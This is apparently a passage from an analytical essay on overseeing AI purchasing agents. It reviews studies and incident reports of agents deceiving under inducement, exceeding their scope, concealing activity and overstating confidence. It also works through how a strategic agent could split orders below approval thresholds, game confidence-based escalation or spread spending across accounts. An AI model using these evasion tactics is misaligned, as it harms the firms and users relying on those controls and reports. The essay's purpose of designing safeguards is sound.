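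Ordinary mistakes shouldn't become five times as common because a false report now benefits the agent. In the tool-use tasks, every kind of inducement, including weaker checking, raised the rate of false reports in every model. This pattern looks more like strategic behavior than anything in the studies above.

But there are reasons not to accept this conclusion fully. Some of the inducements also show what the agent's superiors apparently want. In one, a department asks it to preserve the original conclusion of an insurance assessment without reopening the review. An agent that then hides contradictory evidence may be too obedient rather than pursuing an aim of its own. And when Xu and colleagues added more inducements to the same tasks, one by one, Claude Opus 5's rate of deception fell from 59 per cent with one inducement to 19 per cent with four, largely because it refused more often.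 One wouldn't expect this from an agent that deceives whenever it has enough to gain.

### Forty-four incidents

Benchmarks don't show how agents behave in ordinary work. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and scores each for overreach and deception. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the intended scope, and deception as the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence.

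Twenty-five of the 44 cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had applied it.

The 44 cases can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody counted the tasks that went well. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of what models can do, and its staff picked them as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened in real use. Twenty-one of those 24 were in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, which may reflect how much Anthropic discloses more than how its models behave. The other two were submitted anonymously, and METR doesn't say whether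 they came from one company or two. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

Selection also affects the most reassuring finding, because an agent that successfully erased its traces would probably not appear in a catalogue of known incidents. METR says it can't rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or didn't report. It compiled the catalogue for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and could redact their non-public information. METR judged that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but not to make them very hard to shut down.

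The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave the count as 44, but later incidents look more serious. Smyth and colleagues describe how OpenAI agents that were meant to run in isolation worked together to break into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. METR examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Britain's AI Security Institute has reported a separate incident with signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours". Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to make its earlier activity look harmless when challenged.

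Even a full transcript may not be enough to establish why an agent did something. In July, Anthropic based its explanation of four security incidents on what its model Claude had written about its own beliefs. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company withdrew this explanation in September, after rerunning the transcripts and examining the model's internal activity. The company then named recklessness as one of the causes, meaning a tendency to keep working on the assigned task even when that could do harm. A reckless agent has no aim of its own to hide, but its failures are still not random, because it errs towards finishing the task.

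### When the rule is written down

The best evidence on the other side comes from a controlled study in *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026). The study gave models from five families a written policy and a task, such as deleting a file, and recorded whether they asked first. The policy required approval in 600 cases, and the models went ahead without it in 2. In another 268 cases the user refused permission, and no model took the refused action. A program checked this using the final state of the system, not the model's reply.

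None in 268 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4 per cent. If the manager refuses five orders a month, an agent at that upper limit would override her about once every fourteen months. This is encouraging for a principal whose agent knows the rules.

Another part of *DelegationBench* tested ten models under vague rules. The models first judged proposed actions in 48 scenarios, then carried out the same tasks themselves. All ten asked the user less often when acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 per cent of its judgments but in only 4.2 per cent of the tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear. *DelegationBench* also cites *AuthorizationBench*, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5 to 26.6 per cent of runs.

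Agents may also get approval for one thing and do another. In six banking tasks from *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, the agent's action didn't match a prior approval in 21 of 159 attempts. In five of those, the mismatch was in the amount. An agent that asks for approval every time can evidently still do something the reviewer didn't approve. The counts don't show whether the 21 mismatches were mistakes.

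The models in the 600 cases also had little to gain from breaking the rule, so their good record has the same weakness as the earlier record of 300 clean tasks.

### If mistakes become rarer and divergence doesn't

Suppose the firm's honest mistakes cost 180 dollars a month, as before, and the manager thinks there is a 0.6 per cent chance that her agent is strategic. If a strategic agent would cost her 3,333 dollars a month, divergence adds 20 dollars to her expected monthly loss. Suppose also that each new generation of models halves the loss from mistakes but doesn't change the loss from divergence.

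| Generation | Mistakes ($ a month) | Divergence ($ a month) | Total ($ a month) | Share from divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 180 | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| 1 | 90 | 20 | 110 | 18% |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 65 | 31% |
| 3 | 22.50 | 20 | 42.50 | 47% |
| 4 | 11.25 | 20 | 31.25 | 64% |

The agent is no less loyal than before, and the firm's total losses have fallen by 84 per cent. But most of the loss now comes from divergence, which the manager's checks for honest mistakes may do little to reduce. She may also be less inclined to look for divergence because total losses are so much lower.

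Divergence can make up a growing share of the loss even as it falls. If each generation multiplies the loss from mistakes by $r$ and the loss from divergence by $d$, the ratio of divergence to mistakes is multiplied by $d/r$. With $r$ = 0.5 and $d$ = 0.8, divergence rises from 10 to 42 per cent of the loss after four generations. Its share stays the same only if both fall at the same rate, and it shrinks if divergence falls faster.

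The evidence is mixed on whether bias or variance is falling faster. In the optimisation experiment by Hägele and colleagues, bias fell faster than variance, the opposite of the assumption in the table. On hard questions, variance remained the main obstacle for larger models. On easy questions, larger models made more consistent errors, and ordering gloves is closer to an easy question than a hard one. In the flight experiment by Priyanshu and colleagues, the gap between rich and poor users grew from $13 with GPT-5-nano to $74 with GPT-5-mini and $107 with GPT-5, but was $92 with the newer GPT-5.5. Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally deceived less under inducement in tool-use tasks but slightly more in coding.

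A better test would run the same purchasing tasks on successive models and report bias (the average overpayment) and variance (the scatter around it) separately, in dollars. The table would be roughly right if the scatter halved while the average overpayment stayed the same, and wrong if both halved. Incident counts would be more useful if they were reported with the number of actions the agents had taken, since a higher count could mean that people are using more agents or looking harder for incidents.

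The manager can run a small version of this test by sorting the agent's errors into those that cost the firm money and those that saved it money, including errors nobody complained about because they favoured the firm. If the agent is misreading units, it should make some of each. If nearly all the errors cost money and the same supplier keeps benefiting, they are probably not random. To tell bias from strategy, she can then lower the approval threshold and see whether the agent starts splitting purchases to stay below it.

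## Spending caps, approval thresholds and split transactions

Lowering the approval threshold is a useful test of an agent but may be a weak safeguard, because a strategic agent can respond by placing more, smaller orders. How much it can spend this way without approval depends on the firm's other limits. People tend to call all of these limits spending caps, although they do different things.

Per-transaction limits and approval thresholds apply to each payment separately, so they don't cap what the agent spends in a year. A rolling-window limit does, because it applies to the agent's total spending over a recent period, such as the last 30 days. A total budget applies to spending over a fixed period, such as a calendar month.

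| Limit | What it bounds | Most the agent can spend in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Per-transaction limit of $1,000 | Any single payment | No maximum |
| Approval threshold of $500 | Any single payment that nobody reviews | No maximum |
| Rolling limit of $2,000 per 30 days | Spending in any 30 days | $26,000 |
| Total budget of $2,000 per calendar month | Spending in each month | $24,000 |

Under the monthly budget, an agent can spend 2,000 dollars on 31 January and another 2,000 the next day. The rolling limit prevents this but allows slightly more spending over the year, because an agent that spends 2,000 dollars on 1 January and again every 30 days can make thirteen payments instead of twelve.

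A spending cap also has to block payments to limit spending. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a company's staff and the AI models they use. In one example, a monthly rule emails the user at 90 per cent of the allowance and blocks further use at 100 per cent. Every rule is on by default, because a cap that someone forgot to enable "silently does nothing". But a separate setting controls whether an enabled rule can block use.

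### Forty purchases of 490 dollars

Suppose an error-prone agent's mistaken purchases range evenly from 0 to 5,000 dollars, and the reviewer stops every mistake she sees. A threshold of 500 dollars sends her 90 per cent of the mistakes. It sends her 99 per cent of their value, because the ones she doesn't see are all small. If $A$ is the threshold and $M$ the largest possible mistake, the average amount that escapes review per mistake is

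$$\frac{A^2}{2M} = \frac{500^2}{2 \times 5{,}000} = 25 \text{ dollars}$$

Without the threshold, it would be 2,500 dollars. This is an excellent result for such a simple rule.

Now suppose a strategic agent makes 40 purchases of 490 dollars each. It spends 19,600 dollars, and the reviewer sees none of it.

If the firm halves the threshold to 250 dollars, the average amount that escapes review per mistake falls by three-quarters, to 6.25 dollars. The strategic agent can still spend 19,600 dollars unreviewed by making 80 purchases of 245 dollars each. It has to place more orders, which is easy for software, although random audits would make the extra orders riskier.

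A total budget works much better here. With a budget of 2,000 dollars a month, only four of the 490-dollar purchases go through, and the agent can't spend more than 24,000 dollars a year however it divides its orders. The office manager's firm has a monthly budget of 10,000 dollars, so it would lose control of 20 such purchases a month, or 9,800 dollars.

The firm can't cut its budget to 2,000 dollars, because it needs gloves and monitors. Mao and colleagues describe the same dilemma in agent payments generally, where loose policies allow large unauthorised payments and tight ones get in the way of legitimate work. Suppose the firm needs 7,000 dollars of supplies in most months and 10,000 in its busiest. It needs 87,000 dollars a year, but a monthly budget of 10,000 allows 120,000. The agent could spend the extra 33,000 without leaving the firm short of supplies. If the firm also capped annual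 spending at 90,000 dollars, the extra would fall to 3,000, and the firm could still spend 10,000 in its busiest month.

The manager could also apply the approval threshold to a running total. If she reviews every order that takes the month's unreviewed spending with one supplier above 500 dollars, an agent that favours that supplier can get one 490-dollar order a month past her instead of forty. This wouldn't help if the supplier could sell under several names.

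### Rules against splitting

Employers had this problem with people long before they had it with software. US federal employees can make small purchases with a government card, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids them to split larger purchases into smaller ones. *Split Purchases*, a section of the US Army's purchasing rules, defines a split purchase as intentionally breaking down a known requirement to stay within the cardholder's single purchase limit, or below the amount at which stricter purchasing rules begin.

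The Army's examples of split transactions go beyond two same-day orders to one shop and include similar items from several merchants, orders spread over a longer period, and purchases by several cardholders under the same supervisor. A monthly service also counts if each payment is below the threshold but the known yearly total is above it.

Each of these is a split because the buyer knew the whole requirement at the start. In one of the Army's examples, a cardholder gets a request for 6,000 dollars of goods on Monday and orders them. On Wednesday the same customer asks for another 5,000 dollars of goods from the same vendor, and the cardholder orders those too. This is allowed because he didn't know about the second request when he placed the first order. But the card statement would look the same if he had known. To tell whether her agent split the workbench purchase, the office manager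 would need to see the technician's original request, not just the agent's summary of it.

American banking law deals with splitting in two ways. Banks must report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars, and they add up the deposits they know a customer has made on the same business day, so two deposits of 6,000 dollars lead to a report. Breaking up deposits to avoid the report is also a crime, called structuring, even if the customer earned the money honestly. The criminal law is needed because the daily total can't catch someone who deposits 9,500 dollars on Monday and 9,500 on Tuesday. But a shopkeeper whose insurance covers only 10,000 dollars of cash might innocently make the same deposits to stay within that limit.

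A ban on structuring works partly because people fear prison. An agent told not to split its orders faces no such penalty, so the firm is better off with limits that apply to the combined total of its payments.

### How economists measure it

Nobody can tell from a single contract whether an official chose its value to stay below a threshold, but the pattern is visible across thousands of contracts. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a 2006 Czech reform that let public bodies choose which firms to invite to bid for contracts with an expected value below a new threshold. Above it, they generally had to let any firm compete.

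An earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), explains the measurement. Palguta and Pertold drew a histogram of contract values, with one bar for every 250,000 Czech crowns (about 12,500 dollars). They left out the bars just below the threshold, fitted a smooth curve to the rest, and used the curve to estimate how many contracts those bars would have held without a threshold. Bunching is the surplus of actual contracts over that estimate.

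Construction had 581 more contracts just below the threshold than the curve predicted. This surplus was more than nine times the number expected in an average bar in that range. The surplus was smaller for services and smallest for goods, perhaps because it is easier to check the cost of a computer than the cost of a building. Across all three categories, the surplus was about 11 per cent of the contracts that used the new procedure.

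Palguta and Pertold also compared the histograms with those from before the reform, because the smooth curve is an assumption and officials may like round numbers even without a threshold. The number of contracts in the last bar below the threshold rose by 156 per cent for construction, 113 per cent for goods and 182 per cent for services. The spike also stayed at the legal threshold when construction prices changed, which it wouldn't have done if public bodies had simply needed buildings of that size.

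The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms with untraceable owners. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) examined reforms from 2012 and 2016 and still found contracts concentrated below Czech thresholds.

Hungary made a similar reform in 2011, with a threshold of 25 million forints (about 90,000 dollars). *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017) found a large new spike in contracts just below the threshold and a gap just above it. Prices relative to the expected value were 9 per cent higher just below the threshold than just above, and the winning firms were about 32 per cent less productive.

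These gaps overstate the effect of the looser rules, because buyers who moved their contracts below the threshold probably differed from the rest. After correcting for this, Szucs estimated that the freedom to choose bidders raised prices by 6 to 8 per cent and lowered the winners' productivity by 10 to 12 per cent. Buyers would also give up more of a contract's value to stay below the threshold when a politically connected firm was bidding. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), reaches the same conclusions about prices, productivity and connected firms.

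### Why a spike can be innocent

Palguta and Pertold name three possible motives for staying just below a threshold. An official may want to help a favoured supplier, save himself work, or save his organisation the time and cost of an open competition. The last motive can be good for the public, so staying just below a threshold is not enough to show wrongdoing.

Manipulating contract values to stay below thresholds seems to have been common in Italy. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022) found that public works contracts bunched just below two thresholds in administrations led by appointed officials, such as ministries, but not in those led by elected officials. The manipulated contracts took less time and had shorter delays and smaller cost overruns, though the same suppliers won more often. Coviello and colleagues think the appointed officials were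 mainly getting round rules that were too strict.

Bunching can also happen without splitting. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, give the example of a Colombian buyer with a threshold of 7,112 dollars who needs something that should cost 7,250. He can shift the contract by estimating its value at 6,900, or split it into two contracts of 4,000 each. Shifting leaves the number of contracts unchanged and mostly affects those that would have been slightly above the threshold, while splitting adds contracts and can bring purchases that were originally much larger below the threshold.

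Ivars and Olave Cruz also searched directly for splits, meaning contracts from the same buyer with similar types, dates, values and durations. They found mainly shifting at the lower of Colombia's two thresholds, while splitting seemed to be more common at the higher one. Manipulation around the lower threshold did almost no measurable harm to the results.

The effects can be mixed even within one country. Castro Mendez, Yarygina and Villalba Ortega found in *Discretionary Procurement Flexibilization* that when Chile relaxed its procurement rules during the pandemic, purchasing became faster and contracts bunched just below a threshold. Unit prices rose in larger contracts but not in smaller ones.

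Estimates of the best threshold vary widely. Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied US federal contracts around a threshold that rose from 100,000 to 150,000 dollars. He found strong bunching but concluded that splitting did not cause it, and contracts under the stricter rules had worse outcomes. He estimated that officials who shared the government's aims handled more than 82 per cent of transactions, and that the best threshold would be 345,000 dollars. Szucs's simulations for Hungary put the best threshold there at about 21,000 dollars, less than a quarter of the actual one.

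The two countries' spikes look much alike, so they can't explain the difference. In Carril's model, the difference depends on how many government buyers can be trusted with freedom. The office manager faces the same question about a single agent, and as earlier sections showed, she has no good estimate of the probability that it is strategic.

She can still draw her own histogram. Suppose a smooth curve predicts 10 orders a year between 450 and 500 dollars, and she finds 30. The 20 extra orders, worth about 9,500 dollars in total, are few enough to check by hand. Some will have an innocent explanation, since many shops price things at 499 dollars and staff may have learned to ask for whatever needs no approval. If she moves the threshold to 300 dollars and the extra orders move with it, shop prices are no longer a good explanation.

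The absence of a spike is much weaker evidence. Czech officials had little reason to hide their spike, because a contract just below the threshold appeared legal. An agent that expects the manager to check a histogram doesn't need to cluster its order amounts just below the threshold.

### AI agents near a limit

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave near a spending limit. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) had 16 models shop for a user who had stated a maximum price. They changed one feature of an otherwise suitable product at a time and recorded whether the model bought it without asking.

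Under neutral or permissive instructions, the models bought the product in 91 to 99 per cent of cases, whether it cost 12 per cent of the maximum or 90 per cent. When it cost 120 per cent of the maximum, they bought it in 0.4 per cent of cases, and even the models that had bought most freely never did. Below the maximum, price affected purchases only when the instructions were cautious. Under one cautious wording, the models bought 72 per cent of the cheapest fashion items but 49 per cent of those near the maximum.

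The models respected a limit that existed only as text, which is reassuring, but they seem to have treated it as permission to spend anything up to that amount. They also bought 89 per cent of the time when the information they had described the product as a poor match for the user's taste. Shimizu and colleagues asked 15 people to judge the purchases as if they were the user, and these people were far more careful. Even for the most favourable product, 37 of their 63 judgments were against buying without confirmation.

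This looks like systematic bias rather than strategy, because the models could not choose the price or split the purchase. It could still be expensive. If a user sets a maximum of 100 dollars for something that usually costs 60, a seller who guesses the maximum can charge 90, and such agents will buy almost as often.

Models don't always respect limits. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economies with a limit on how much of an asset a trader could hold. In one of three settings, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the limit in 2 per cent of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 94 per cent. In another, no model broke it. A principal who relies on the agent to observe a written limit can therefore expect compliance to vary with the model and the situation.

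A limit in software is more dependable, but an agent can still do the wrong thing within it. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, who work for a company that sells access controls for agents, tested this in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). A customer-service agent with a limit of 500 dollars per call received a request for a 1,200-dollar refund. It was supposed to refund nothing and pass the request on. In 60 trials with six models, no refund above 500 dollars went through, but in nine trials the agent issued a partial refund of exactly 500 dollars, which nobody had requested or approved.

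Seven of the nine came from one model, Qwen 3.5, and the agents may just have been trying to help. They still replaced a request that needed a human decision with a payment that could go through without one. A per-call limit also can't stop an agent from making further calls for the remaining 700 dollars, although Stettler and colleagues report no agent that did so. They suggest instead that, in such cases, the software release a refund only after it has a record that the customer accepted the amount or a manager authorised it.

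*SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which agents pay each other. It describes the general problem that each payment in a sequence can be valid while the sequence as a whole goes beyond what the user intended. The paper recommends that future systems also consider how much an agent has already spent, how often it pays and whom it pays.

Ordinary security tools may not look for plans to split payments. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a scanner for jailbreaks (prompts meant to switch off a model's safety training) didn't flag a stated plan to split a payment, but a language model acting as judge flagged it.

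### What a total budget misses

A total budget applies however the agent divides its purchases, so it is the most useful of these limits against a strategic agent. But it only limits how much money leaves the account. With a budget of 10,000 dollars a month, the firm can still overpay its agent's favoured supplier by 3,333 dollars, as calculated earlier, and nothing unusual will appear in the budget. The Hungarian contracts just below the threshold were also within their limit, and the public still paid more for less productive suppliers.

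The agent can also commit the firm to future payments. Suppose it signs a three-year software contract at 400 dollars a month. The first payment is below the approval threshold and uses 4 per cent of the monthly budget, but the firm now owes 14,400 dollars. The Army's rule on recurring services would catch this because it counts the known yearly total. To do the same, the firm's software would have to count a contract's value when the agent signs it.

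Other commitments have no price. An agent might agree to buy only from one seller, give a supplier the firm's customer list in return for a discount, or accept that a purchase is final. Shimizu and colleagues found that as instructions became more permissive, the share of cases in which models held back from a non-refundable hotel booking fell from 81 to 10 per cent. The price was always within the user's maximum, so a spending cap would have allowed every booking.

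A budget can also fail because it covers only one account. If the agent has the company card with its 10,000-dollar budget, a marketplace account with 5,000 dollars of credit and a cloud account that bills the firm at the end of the month, no single limit covers all three. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which AI agents overran their computing budgets, notes that a cap set by one provider can be very hard to bypass but can't limit the total across several providers. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern about groups of agents that spread their payments over several identities, each of which stays within its own limit.

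The same thing can happen when an agent passes work to other agents. If each new agent gets its own allowance of 2,000 dollars, an agent with a 2,000-dollar budget can raise the total to 22,000 by handing out ten jobs. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for programs with several agents, prevents this by taking the second agent's allowance out of the first one's. An early version had a bug that could increase the first agent's allowance instead, which the developers have since fixed. The framework still has no information about what models cost, so its dollar limit works only if the application built on it charges each expense to the budget.

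The firm's simplest solution is to make every card and account draw on one prepaid balance and to refuse credit elsewhere. Opening more accounts then gives the agent no more money to spend, though it could still sign the three-year contract.

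## Escalation rules that rely on the agent's own confidence

An approval threshold selects orders for review by price, but price is a poor guide to which orders are wrong. The office manager's firm may buy the same 900-dollar printer every year without trouble, while a 180-dollar order for gloves goes wrong because the agent misread the unit. A common alternative is to escalate based on the agent's confidence. The agent estimates its chance of getting a task right, acts if the estimate is high enough, and otherwise asks a human.

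This works very well for an error-prone agent. Suppose the firm's agent places 200 orders a month and gets 4 wrong, as before. It is 99.5 per cent sure of each of 180 orders and 84.5 per cent sure of each of the other 20, and both figures are accurate. On average, 3.1 of the 4 mistakes are among the 20 doubtful orders, so the manager sees more than three-quarters of the mistakes by reviewing a tenth of the orders. If she reviewed 20 random orders a month instead, she would see about one mistake every two or three months.

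### Asking when help would matter

Doubt alone isn't always a good reason to ask, since the manager may know no more about gloves than the agent does. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) base the decision on whether help would improve the result. Suppose the principal limits the share of tasks that the agent may handle alone, among those where help would make the result materially better. They prove that the rule that meets this limit with the fewest requests is to ask whenever the probability that help would improve the result is above a threshold.

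In practice nobody knows this probability, and nobody finds out whether help would have mattered unless the agent asks. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm therefore gives each task a score and requests help on every task above a threshold and on a random share of the tasks below it. The algorithm lowers the threshold when help matters on a task below it, which leads to more requests, and raises the threshold slightly when help matters on a task above it. Over time, this keeps the share of missed requests close to the limit even if the scores are poor, although poor scores lead to more requests.

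The tests covered medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics, with three models from 2024 and 2025. The baseline was to let each model decide when to ask, and the comparison was made at the same share of missed requests. Scores learned from the task's text led to fewer requests than the baseline in all 12 combinations of task and model. The model's own confidence was a much less dependable score and sometimes led to more requests than the baseline.

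The formal guarantee is weak for a small firm. With settings from one of the tests, in which the algorithm requests help on a tenth of low-scoring tasks, the firm would need about 10,000 orders on which help mattered before it could be 95 per cent sure of exceeding its limit by no more than 20 percentage points. At four such orders a month, that takes two centuries. (In the tests, the share did settle near its target.)

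For a principal who suspects her agent, a bigger problem is that the guarantee limits the number of missed requests for help but not the cost of each one. Suppose help would matter on 40 orders a year and the firm accepts missing 10 per cent of them. An error-prone agent would miss four fairly ordinary orders. If the score comes from the agent's own confidence, a strategic agent could make sure the four it missed were the most expensive.

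### The price of overstating

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent that gains both from reporting its confidence accurately and from acting without further approval. Its payoff is

$$V = w_C \, S(r, p) + w_A \, q(r) \, R$$

Here $p$ is the agent's true chance of success, $r$ is the chance it reports, and $S$ is a score for the accuracy of the report. The report gets the action approved with probability $q(r)$, and the agent receives the task reward $R$ only with approval. The weights $w_C$ and $w_A$ set how much calibration and autonomy matter, respectively.

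The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the reported chance and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.6, the rule lets the agent act alone when it reports 0.8 or above, and the calibration weight is 1. If the agent honestly reports 0.6, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If it reports 0.8, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8², or 0.28. Overstating adds 0.04 to the penalty, so the agent overstates whenever acting alone is worth more than 0.04 to it. With a task reward of 1, an autonomy weight of 0.05 is enough.

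The cost is the square of the exaggeration, so small exaggerations are very cheap. Claiming 80 per cent instead of 75 costs only 0.0025.

The trilemma is that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence truthfully and act without asking if some of the most useful actions fall below the confidence threshold. In those cases, it can ask for permission, overstate its confidence, or choose something safer and less useful, such as a standard workbench that doesn't quite fit the technician's room. This is true almost by definition, since a truthful report of 60 per cent can't pass a threshold of 80. The condition under which the agent overstates its confidence is more useful to a principal, because it suggests raising the threshold to allow for the exaggeration.

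Suppose she wants the agent to act alone only if its true chance of being right is at least 80 per cent. The table shows what happens if she sets the confidence threshold at 80 per cent, and what threshold she would need instead.

| Value of acting alone | True chances the agent reports as 80% | Threshold that keeps out chances below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70% to 80% | 90% |
| 0.04 | 60% to 80% | 100% |
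| 0.09 | 50% to 80% | None |
| 0.25 | 30% to 80% | None |

When acting alone is worth 0.09 to the agent, even a threshold of 100 per cent lets through tasks with a true 70 per cent chance of success. The fix also assumes that acting alone is worth the same on every task and that the principal knows how much. An agent that favours one supplier would break the first assumption, because it gains more from the workbench than from gloves.

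### Checking reports against results

The principal can also compare the agent's reports with what happened. If every order that the agent reports at 80 per cent really has a 60 per cent chance of success, about 150 orders are enough to detect the overstatement with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. But if the agent overstates only one report in ten, the average success rate is 78 per cent, and the same formula gives about 15,000 orders, which is more than six years of the firm's purchasing.

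An agent can pass this check and still defeat the escalation rule. Suppose half its orders have a 95 per cent chance of being right and the other half 65 per cent. If it reports 80 per cent for all of them, 80 per cent turn out right on average, and a rule that escalates orders below 80 per cent escalates none of them. The reports are accurate on average, but because they are identical, they can't be used to choose which orders to review. Lovén and colleagues point out that standard calibration audits measure only this kind of average accuracy.

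The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 100 tasks, they sampled up to 32 answers and calculated a confidence for each from the probabilities the model had given to its words. A program then chose the answer with the highest payoff under each of 540 combinations of settings per model. On the main model, Qwen-2.5-7B, choosing among 32 answers for accuracy alone halved the Brier penalty. Adding the largest reward for clearing the threshold made the penalty 41 per cent higher than with no such reward.

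The effect was clearest on tasks that the model usually failed. With a threshold of 70 per cent, 66 per cent of the chosen answers to these tasks had a confidence between 70 and 80 per cent, compared with 19 per cent when the program made no choice. Economists found the same kind of bunching in Czech contracts, although here the reports cluster just above the threshold. The other two models showed it too. The program chose answers with the same payoff formula that predicts the bunching, which makes the result less impressive than it looks. The models had nothing to gain from overstating their confidence and did not learn to do so. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether training would produce the same pattern.

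### Two ways to take the decision away from the agent

One proposed remedy is enforced commitment. The principal decides in advance which tasks the agent may do alone, and the rest go to a person or system competent to do them. Enforcement is an assumption of the model, since an agent with the payoff above would still gain by breaking the commitment. Enforcement also works only for rules that someone can check without relying on the agent. For example, the firm's software can enforce "printer paper from an approved supplier", but not "orders you are at least 80 per cent sure of".

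The other remedy is a separate critic, a model that estimates the chance of success and is rewarded only for accuracy. This gives it no incentive to overstate that chance, but it needs as much information about the task as the agent has. A critic that had only the agent's description of the workbench order would lack that information. Even small errors matter, because the share of unsuitable tasks that get through grows roughly in proportion to the critic's error.

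### Honest mistakes as cover

In the trilemma, a false report always carries some penalty for the agent. Many principals can penalize a false report only by trusting the agent less next time. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines whether that is enough to keep an agent honest.

A user has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always succeeds but takes effort worth 0.50, or pay an agent 0.10 to try, whether or not it succeeds. She should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 60 per cent. That chance is 85 per cent on easy tasks and 15 per cent on hard ones, and only the agent knows which kind a task is. An honest agent reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most fees over two rounds. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has, or how often it finds tasks easy.

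Suppose she assumes that all reports are honest. If the agent reports 85 per cent confidence and then fails, she puts it down to bad luck, because an honest agent that reports 85 per cent still fails 15 per cent of the time. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore claim 85 per cent, collect the fee, fail, and keep her trust. This means that honest reporting is not an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone).

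If the user expects some bluffing, a failure lowers her trust in the agent. But if she trusts the agent enough to forgive one failure, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, a patient agent bluffs only some of the time, while an agent that cares mainly about the first fee still bluffs every time. A user who becomes more trusting may get less honest reports.

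Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's role. They told it that it was strategic and gave it its true chance of success on each task. The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the hard tasks, where it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98 per cent of the easy ones. This was less bluffing than the theory predicts. Where the best strategy was to bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed 72 per cent of the time. In situations where the user was certain to accept a report of high confidence, the model's payoff estimates implied that she would accept it only about two times in three, so a model that predicted the user better might bluff more.

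The user gains 0.25 when she delegates an easy task and loses 0.45 when she delegates a hard one, so one successful bluff cancels the gain from nearly two easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who takes the agent's reports at face value loses 68 per cent of what she would have gained from an honest agent, and that 71 per cent of this loss comes from information the reports no longer contain. Even if she knows how often the agent bluffs, she can't tell which reports are bluffs, so she has to accept some bad ones or reject good ones. Discounting the reports correctly would recover only about a fifth of the original gains.

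More capable agents do less damage because they find fewer tasks hard. If all agents are strategic, a user who takes their stated confidence at face value loses 562 per cent of the possible gains when no agents are highly able, and 36 per cent when all are. In the first case, she would be far better off without an agent.

### When both sides want the same thing

Overman and Bayati (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Oversight Game*. In their model, the agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can correct or stop an action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. They prove that, under two conditions, the human is never worse off when the agent gains by acting instead of asking.

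The main condition is that the interaction is a potential game, meaning that one shared quantity measures what either side gains by changing its own behaviour. The other condition, the "ask-burden" assumption, roughly rules out cases in which the human benefits from the asking itself.

A single purchase shows that the guarantee depends mainly on the potential-game condition. Suppose the agent wants to buy the 900-dollar workbench, and the manager would replace it with the 600-dollar one if she reviewed the order. Ignoring the time spent asking and reviewing, this is a potential game only if her correction changes both sides' payoffs by the same amount. The correction saves the firm 300 dollars, so the agent would also have to gain the equivalent of 300 dollars. An agent that favours the expensive supplier loses from the correction, so the guarantee no longer applies. The ask-burden assumption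 only requires here that a question burdens the manager at least as much as it burdens the agent.

In the main version of the Oversight Game, the agent and the human have identical rewards, so anything that benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati say they have cooperative agents in mind, and they treat the conditions as something for designers to build in. They also give weaker guarantees for interests that differ slightly. If each side's private interests are worth at most $\kappa$ per step, the human can lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, private interests worth one dollar a step could cost the human up to 400 dollars.

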